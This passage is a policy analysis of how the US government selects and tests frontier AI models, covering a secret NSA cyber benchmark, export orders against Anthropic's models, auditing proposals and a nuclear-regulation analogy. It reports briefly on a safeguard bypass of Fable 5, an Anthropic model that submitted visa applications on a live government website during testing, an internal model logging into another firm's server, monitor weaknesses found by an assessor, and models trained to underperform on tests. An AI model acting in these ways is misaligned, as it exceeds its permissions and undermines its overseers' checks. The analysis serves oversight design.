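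1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold for designation.
2. The Director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA's director and White House advisers.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
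4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government may together choose which partners get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

The government decides which models are covered, but developers decide whether to submit them. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or clearance, and it sets no penalty for companies that don't take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the final decision on which models are covered is made by an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's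 most secret networks, so it knows a great deal about hacking, but it has little experience of regulating companies.

The order has no compute threshold, so the NSA could designate Larkfield's internal model, but only if Larkfield submitted it for testing. The 30 days also count back from a planned release, so they never begin for a model that Larkfield does not plan to release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Participating companies may get closer help with security from government agencies, but they can also expect probing questions about their training data and test results.

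### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to complete the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The official did not say what it contained. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not released it by 10 September.

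No public version appears to have followed by early December, so the public does not know how many models the NSA has designated or whether any company has declined to submit one.

The administration has meanwhile put its effort into a separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) The companies promised internal controls, oversight by their boards and outside auditors, whom each company will choose for itself. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a turn away from the government scrutiny envisaged in the June order. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors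 by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January.

### The order against Anthropic

Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most advanced model in June 2026 and was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

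The directive was an export control, a restriction on sending sensitive technology to foreigners. Such an order could apply inside Anthropic's offices because American rules can treat an export as including access given to a foreigner within the country. The government cited "national security authorities", but Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

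A warning from another company prompted the order. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that, according to the government, a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, giving users the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic called the technique simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses.

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, ending an 18-day full restriction on Fable 5. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

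The episode gives some support to the case for government choice, because officials were able to act on a warning about a particular model without waiting for an accident or a new law. But the government relied on a tip from a company, and it never published enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether the danger justified the order. The order was also badly matched to the problem, since it was aimed at foreigners but cut off American customers too, including any who were using Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software.

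It also makes Executive Order 14409 look less voluntary. Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the order signed that same month disclaims any power of preclearance. His statement and the order are legally compatible because the disclaimer covers only the order's own process, not the government's other powers. A developer could decline to submit a model to the NSA and later receive an export directive about it. Some companies may submit their models early to avoid a surprise. Others may decide that a directive is less likely if officials know less about the model.

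### The request to OpenAI

In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full launch. Officials did not have to claim a legal power because they were only making a request. The limit probably lasted no more than a few weeks, since accounts of the attack on Hugging Face in mid-July describe GPT-5.6 Sol as newly released.

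OpenAI said it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The distinction is useful because an agency can be the best judge of whether a model is dangerous but a poor judge of which hospital or software firm should have it, especially if companies can lobby for access.

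### Secret criteria and no appeal

Larkfield can calculate for itself whether a model is covered by a compute threshold, but it has to ask the government if the test is a classified benchmark. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises developers of models with significant cyber abilities to expect this. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that secrecy could let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified tests with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act.

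The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on the tests, and the questions might reveal which software flaws American intelligence has discovered. But the government could publish the kinds of ability it tests for and the number of models it has designated without revealing the questions or the flaws.

The order also gives companies no right they can enforce in court, whereas a developer designated by the European Commission can ask for a reassessment after six months. The difference matters little while participation is voluntary, because a company that disagrees with the NSA can ignore the designation. It would matter much more if designation forced a company to hand over its model or delay a release. Anthropic got out of the export directive by negotiating for two weeks with the department that had issued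 it.

### Political pressure

Anthropic and the administration were in conflict before the June directive. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive.

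None of this proves that the export order was a reprisal. The government had a specific warning about Fable 5, and it also held back an OpenAI model, though OpenAI was not part of that dispute. Still, Anthropic received a binding order while OpenAI received a request. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the risks justified the difference, so an agency that can choose models in secret will be suspected of reprisal even when it chooses fairly.

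The government's own testers are not well protected from political pressure either. The Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), two former officials say that the administration recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI lost one director within days of hiring him in April and another a few months later, and it has stopped publishing its research. Supporters of the new arrangement think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. But a president can go around a review body that depends on him, as President Nixon did when he bypassed the 40 Committee in 1970.

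### Cyber risk and scarce staff

The June order covers only a model's cyber abilities, so it would not pick out a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. It may also miss models that misbehave without any special skill. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that, during testing between May and August 2026, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Filling in a web form takes no hacking ability, so a model with a low score on a cyber benchmark could cause an incident like this.

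The best reply is that cyber ability is one of the easier dangers to test and the one the NSA knows most about. OpenAI's blueprint would have officials evaluate loss of control and recursive self-improvement too, but Khan points out that neither has an accepted measure. An agency that had to designate models on those grounds today would rely heavily on opinion. Starting with cyber ability alone is therefore reasonable, as long as nobody treats a model's absence from the NSA's list as evidence that the model is safe.

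Staffing is a more immediate problem. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The June order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service says the order leaves the resources for the benchmark unclear. Khan estimates that a draft House bill would provide roughly $100 million a year, but the office would still have to compete with AI companies' salaries for the few people who can do the work.

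The small number of developers makes the task more manageable. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs and argues that government might be able to assess them itself, without first building an industry of licensed private assessors. If CAISSI had two teams that each took 30 days to test a model, they could test about 24 models a year, more than the 17 new ones above 10^26 FLOP that Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply for 2026. But companies often time their releases to match their rivals'. If five models arrived in the same month, the teams could start on only two.

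### Proposals for compulsory evaluation

Congress could require developers to take part in government testing. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply information about their systems on request. They would have to take part before releasing a system, but the system would not have to pass the tests. A company that released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

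OpenAI's blueprint would also make evaluation compulsory, but only once CAISSI had the staff and expertise. The office would test the most capable models before public release, examine their safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them, so the public could see if it had ignored a warning.

Khan describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team looks for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail). She thinks publicity and the threat of liability could be enough for most risks, and she sees value in not placing a single government censor between a company and its customers. She finds the plan much weaker for catastrophic risks, because damages paid afterwards cannot undo a biological attack.

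Khan also criticises the blueprint for letting a developer release a model without penalty if CAISSI misses its deadline. In the example with two teams and five models, the other three could go on sale untested, so the safeguard would fail when officials were busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead. Companies would face some delay, but they would also have a reason to support a larger budget for the testers.

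| Scheme | Who chooses the models | Must developers submit them? | Can government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The Director of the NSA, using a secret cyber benchmark | No | Not under the order |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A threshold for the most capable models, still to be set | Yes, before public release | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A fixed trigger of 10^26 FLOP | Yes, before release | Only if the developer does not take part |
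| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department, through rules | Yes, before release | Generally, until the company carries out the NSA's recommendations, unless officials miss the deadline |

The release tests in all four schemes would not cover Larkfield's model while it stayed internal. OpenAI's blueprint partly fills this gap by proposing separate, periodic assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds, which would cover "highly capable internal deployments". Private assessors certified by CAISSI would carry out these assessments and give CAISSI the results.

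Anthropic went further than OpenAI. On 10 June it proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation safety, in which government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Two days later the government froze Anthropic's models. Anthropic objected that the order lacked an explanation and rested on weak evidence. These objections are consistent with its proposal, because agreed tests are meant to prevent both problems.

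### What Clayton's task force has proposed

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. So far its public work has concerned incidents rather than the choice of models. After the visa applications came to light, the force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton has since said the force is considering compulsory reporting. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter includes the question of whether the law should require companies to notify government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

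Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, claims that the force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If that is accurate, the idea resembles the protections in Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act. The force's report, due around the start of February 2027, will cover standards for advanced models, but the force does not appear to have proposed making the NSA's review compulsory.

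Congress is unlikely to impose compulsory evaluation over the president's objection. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin puts the Democrats' new majorities at at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin sees signs that compulsory incident reporting might attract that much support, but thinks a strong standalone AI bill would struggle to.

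## Can the judgement be divided?

An agency needs a developer's knowledge but cannot count on the developer to share it. The head office of a large firm has a similar problem with its managers, who know which projects are worth funding but usually want bigger budgets. Economists call this the delegation problem. In simple cases, they solve it by leaving the decision with the better-informed party but limiting its choices.

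### How much discretion should a developer have?

Bengt Holmström set out the problem in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved a standard version of it in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991). Their approach can be applied to reporting.

Suppose a project's sensitivity, s, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the right amount to disclose is also s. A harmless project needs no disclosure, and the most dangerous one needs a complete file. The developer knows s but prefers to disclose only s − b, where b measures its bias towards silence. If b is 0.1, Larkfield would disclose 0.5 about a project that called for 0.6. The loss to society is the square of the gap between the right amount and the amount disclosed, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

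If the developer has full discretion, the gap is always b and the expected loss is b².

A regulator who knows nothing about the project would do best to require one half every time. Averaging (s − ½)² over all values of s gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

Government can also set a compulsory minimum, m, and let the developer disclose more if it wishes. When s is above m + b, the developer's preferred amount exceeds the minimum, so it discloses s − b and the loss is b². When s is lower, it discloses exactly m and the loss is (s − m)². The average over all projects is

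m³/3 + b³/3 + (1 − m − b)b².

The derivative of this expression with respect to m is m² − b², so the loss is smallest when the minimum equals the bias. Setting m = b gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3, for b up to one half.

| Developer's bias, b | Full discretion | Uninformed regulator | Discretion above a minimum of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0833 | 0.0293 |
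| 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.0833 | 0.0653 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Full discretion does worse than the uninformed regulator once the bias b passes about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) draws the general lesson that someone with authority should delegate when the conflict of interest is small compared with their own uncertainty. In this example, discretion above a minimum does better than both full discretion and the uninformed regulator for any bias below one half. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek's *Optimal Delegation* (2008) gives the conditions under which a simple limit like this one is also better than any more elaborate restriction, and this example meets them.

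The minimum removes 13 percent of the loss from discretion when b is 0.1 and 47 percent when b is 0.35, so it is most useful with the developers that government has least reason to trust.

### What the model leaves out

In practice, government does not know the developer's bias, b, so a low minimum is the safer choice. The formula shows that a minimum improves on full discretion as long as it is less than twice the true bias. Suppose officials suspect a bias of 0.35 and set the minimum there, but the true bias is only 0.1. The expected loss is 0.020, twice what it would have been with no minimum. If they instead set the minimum at 0.1 when the bias is 0.35, the expected loss is 0.082, which is worse than the best possible 0.065 but much better than the 0.1225 under full discretion.

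The model also leaves out the staff time needed to read reports. If that time is scarce, the best minimum is even lower. The model assumes that the developer always files the minimum and never lies. A company that hides a training run discloses nothing about it, whatever the minimum, so the rule needs a way to detect hidden runs.

Two smaller assumptions also matter. The first is that the developer knows s exactly, which is untrue of a company that has avoided testing its model. The second, behind the b² figure, is that a developer can disclose less than nothing about a project with s below b. If the least it can disclose is nothing, the loss under full discretion at b = 0.35 falls from 0.1225 to about 0.094. The break-even point with the uninformed regulator moves from 0.29 to about 0.33, but the compulsory minimum still does better.

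### Notices, fuller reports and records of silence

A low minimum could be a short notice that every developer must send before a large training run, however harmless it thinks the run is. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also starts with notice before every frontier run, but he expects the duty to grow into a risk assessment and perhaps a requirement for approval. The notice alone would take far less work. For the June run, Larkfield would state the planned compute, the number and location of the chips, the start date and what it intends to let the model do inside the company.

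The notice is short and an agency could read every one it received, so government could feasibly require it from 10^25 FLOP, which would also cover Larkfield's internal model.

Belfield suggests collecting usage reports from the largest data centres to detect unreported runs. He describes one proposal in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to chips chosen at random. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about its work.

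The developer would judge when to file a fuller report, using published criteria. Larkfield might decide that a new ability or a strange episode in the logs warranted one. If it decided against a report, it would have to write down what it knew, which criterion it applied, why the case did not meet it and who decided. It would keep this record and show it to an inspector on request.

The record stays in the company's files, so it avoids the danger in the crying wolf model of banking, which is adding to the reports that officials must read. It also exposes choices that a company can otherwise make unseen. If Larkfield reported none of its 30 small updates, for example, the records would show which comparison it had used.

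Inspectors would read only a sample. Suppose Larkfield records 400 decisions in a year, 5 of them wrong, and an inspector draws 40 at random. The sample has about a 59 percent chance of containing none of the 5. To catch a rare and serious mistake, the inspector should also read the decisions with the most at stake.

A company could still avoid making a record by never asking whether it must report. The duty to make one therefore needs a fixed trigger, such as the first internal use of a model or an alert from the security software. When Larkfield's model logged in to another company's server, the alert would have required someone to file an incident report or a reason for not filing one.

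Company lawyers will object that a plaintiff could later use such a record to show that the company saw a danger and kept quiet. That risk discourages candour. Congress could reduce it by giving these records the same protection in lawsuits that Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give to reports.

### How nuclear plants screen their own changes

American nuclear plants already divide the judgement in a similar way. Under the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59, the company operating a reactor decides whether a change to the plant needs approval, in the form of a licence amendment, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) describes the procedure.

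1. The operator's staff check whether the change would alter the technical specifications in the licence, in which case it needs an amendment, or whether another regulation governs it.
2. They screen the change for any adverse effect on what the plant's equipment is designed to do. If they find none, they record their reasons and can go ahead.
3. Otherwise, they write an evaluation against eight criteria. The operator must get an amendment first if, for example, the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident or make a new type of accident possible.
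4. They keep the evaluation, including the reasons why no amendment was necessary, and send the NRC a summary every two years.

The operator must keep records of physical changes until its licence ends, and records of procedures and tests for five years. The NRC can treat failure to carry out the analysis or failure to seek approval as a violation.

The NRC's staff estimated in 2015 that each reactor produced about 475 screenings and 5 evaluations a year, or about 49,000 across the country. The criteria alone led to roughly one amendment request per site every ten years. Operators therefore settle almost every case themselves, an even larger share than the CIA did before 1974. But they work from written criteria and must keep a record of the cases they settle, and inspectors have a right to see it.

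### What the inspectors found

Every three years, a team from one of the NRC's four regional offices visits each plant and examines a sample of these decisions. The NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019) gives the results for five years.

| Year | Items sampled | Findings | Findings as a share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 797 | 22 | 2.8% |
| 2014 | 658 | 11 | 1.7% |
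| 2015 | 680 | 29 | 4.3% |
| 2016 | 780 | 26 | 3.3% |
| 2017 | 461 | 6 | 1.3% |

All 94 findings were at the lowest level of significance. On this evidence, operators usually apply the rule correctly, and their known mistakes have been minor. No comparable figure exists for AI developers or for the CIA projects that never reached a committee.

But the number of findings also depends on how hard inspectors look. In December 2016 the NRC cut this inspection from two weeks to one and moved part of it to another procedure. Findings per 1,000 hours of inspection then fell by almost half, and regional staff said that one week was too short for an effective inspection. In 2016 the rate was 0.7 percent in one region and between 4.6 and 4.9 percent in the other three. Operators in the first region may have been more careful, or its inspectors less strict.

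The criteria leave room for disagreement too. Inspectors told the Inspector General's auditors that the guidance, which the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute wrote and the NRC endorsed, did not clearly define "more than minimal". One inspector with over ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to work out what the phrase meant. The term "reasonably anticipated" in the 2017 framework for pathogen research was similarly unclear.

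The two-yearly summaries were less useful than the inspections, because few people at the NRC read them. In its earlier inquiry, NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process (2014), the Inspector General's office looked at 21 recent reviews of plants' safety documents. Officials were supposed to consider the summaries in these reviews, but only two of the reviews mentioned them. One official who had left them out thought another group was reading them, and another thought regional inspectors used them for something else. The NRC stopped reviewing the summaries in October 2016 on the grounds that inspections gave enough oversight, but it shortened the inspections two months later.

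### The steam generators at San Onofre

The 2014 inquiry concerned the San Onofre plant in California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, installed new steam generators in its two working reactors in 2010 and 2011. It had decided under the rule that it did not need an amendment, which was normal practice. Fifty-three plants had replaced their steam generators without an amendment since 1989, and only six had obtained one first.

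In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspections then found unexpected wear in both reactors, including more than 100 tubes in one reactor that had been rubbing against each other. In June 2013 the operator announced that it would close both reactors permanently. The leak did almost no harm to the public, since the estimated radiation dose was a tiny fraction of the legal limit.

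NRC inspectors had reviewed the steam generator file in 2009, as one of 35 items in a sample, and agreed with the operator's decision. Experts who reopened the file after the shutdown found conclusions with too little support, and unlisted changes of method that the operator should have considered for screening. Because they did not know what else was missing, they could no longer answer some of their own questions. A written record helps later investigators, but it covers only the questions the company considered.

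NRC officials never agreed on whether the operator had needed an amendment. A former deputy head of the regional office thought it had, and that the NRC would not have approved the design. His successor thought, based on what inspectors had reviewed, that no amendment was needed. The acting head of the reactor office said he could not tell because of gaps in the file.

The NRC's own *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) plays down the rule's part in the failure. It calls the problems with the screening "tangential to the technical cause", which was a design error that made the tubes vibrate. It also stresses that the rule only determines when an operator must seek review and does not certify that a change is safe. Both points are fair, but they don't settle whether an approval review would have caught the error. With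 such a review, the NRC's specialists would at least have seen the design before the generators were installed.

### Would the nuclear rule work for AI?

The criteria in the nuclear rule compare each change with the reactor's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers have considered. AI models have no equivalent catalogue of accidents, and an internal model may change every day. Larkfield's training notice and its last full report could be a starting point for comparison, but "more than a minimal increase" in the risk of a loss of control would mean little without an agreed way to measure that risk.

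A reactor operator also needs a licence and has government inspectors based at its plant. An AI developer has neither, so an AI version of the rule would need some other way to make companies take the records seriously. The nuclear rule is good evidence that companies can document thousands of decisions not to seek approval, but much weaker evidence that anyone will notice an important mistake among them.

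### Auditors and verification organisations

Several proposals would bring outside checkers into AI companies. Each suits a different kind of error, and most give the company some control over the checker.

| Check | Error it can catch | Who chooses the checker | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | The developer breaks its own published rules | The developer | The developer |
| Licensed verification organisation | The developer's rules are too weak | The developer, from those the Commerce Department has licensed | The developer |
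| Embedded assessor | The developer overlooks or misjudges what its internal models are doing | The developer, as long as hosting is voluntary | Open to negotiation |
| Whistleblower | Managers hide something on purpose | Nobody | The employee, if the company retaliates |

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for both an annual audit and licensed verification. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, which must explain how the developer decides whether a modified model needs a new public report. An auditor could therefore test whether Larkfield applied its own definition of a substantial modification. But the bill does not expressly require Larkfield to record its decisions not to report, so the auditor might have to reconstruct them from emails and test scores.

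Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses next year's auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

Licensed verification goes further, but applies only to the very largest developers. The verifying organisation judges whether the developer's framework is good enough and whether the developer manages its risks properly, including those from internal use. It reports at least every six months and must send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording before officials see it. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

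The organisation can lose its licence if models it has verified have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives it a reason to report problems, which partly offsets the pressure to please the company that pays it, but it could also lead the organisation to warn about every minor weakness. The threat of lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed organisations from being sued over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

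*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. It also calls for waiting periods when people move between auditors and AI companies, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Another body would audit the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for firms that check the accounts of listed companies. These measures address the right weakness in the FRONTIER Act, which regulates the relationship between company and checker but lets the company choose its checker.

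Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for independent audits and think the top two are not yet feasible. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest could they rule out significant deception. For now, an audit is better at finding an honest mistake in Larkfield's records than a model that Larkfield has left out of them.

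### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials. In one, in March 2026, a staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The assessor found several weaknesses that nobody had known about, so even an honest report from Anthropic could not have disclosed them.

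The second trial followed the attack on Hugging Face. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. On-site access is of limited use to assessors who cannot see the evidence or do not have time to read it.

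The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the assessments run continuously and produce detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, the company could remove sensitive details, but the assessors would control the conclusions. The assessors would have the same access as employees doing similar work, and the company would have to explain any refusal.

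At Larkfield, an assessor on these terms could see how the 300 engineers use the internal model and ask why a particular alert had not led to a report. This access makes the arrangement the best of the proposed checks on honest misjudgement. The NRC's resident inspectors do something similar at nuclear plants, but they work for the government and have a legal right to be there. An AI company can end a voluntary arrangement or choose a different assessor.

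The paper recommends taking serious concerns first to a senior employee and then to the company's board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, assessors would take the worst unresolved cases to government. This gives the company a fair chance to fix a problem but could delay a warning. A reporting law could avoid the delay by requiring assessors to tell the agency and the company about an unreported incident at the same time.

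### Employees who speak up

Auditors and assessors are unlikely to find something that several managers have agreed to hide, but an employee might already know about it. However, SB 53 protects only staff responsible for critical safety risks, so it may not cover most of the 300 engineers who use Larkfield's internal model, even though they could be the first to see the model misbehave.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no section protecting employees from retaliation. It does create a confidential channel that any member of the public, including an engineer, can use to report a critical safety incident. But the Under Secretary must review every report from a developer and only "may" review one from the public. Officials would therefore have to review Larkfield's own account of the login but could ignore an engineer's warning that the account was false. Requiring them to review reports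 from current and former employees would fix this and add little work, since only a few companies are large enough to be covered.

An employee can be mistaken or see only part of what happened, but the written records would help an official check the employee's account quickly. If an engineer said that Larkfield had ignored the login, the official could ask for the record of the decision and compare its reasons with the logs. If there was no record, Larkfield would already have broken the rule, and the official could act on that without first proving that the login was serious.
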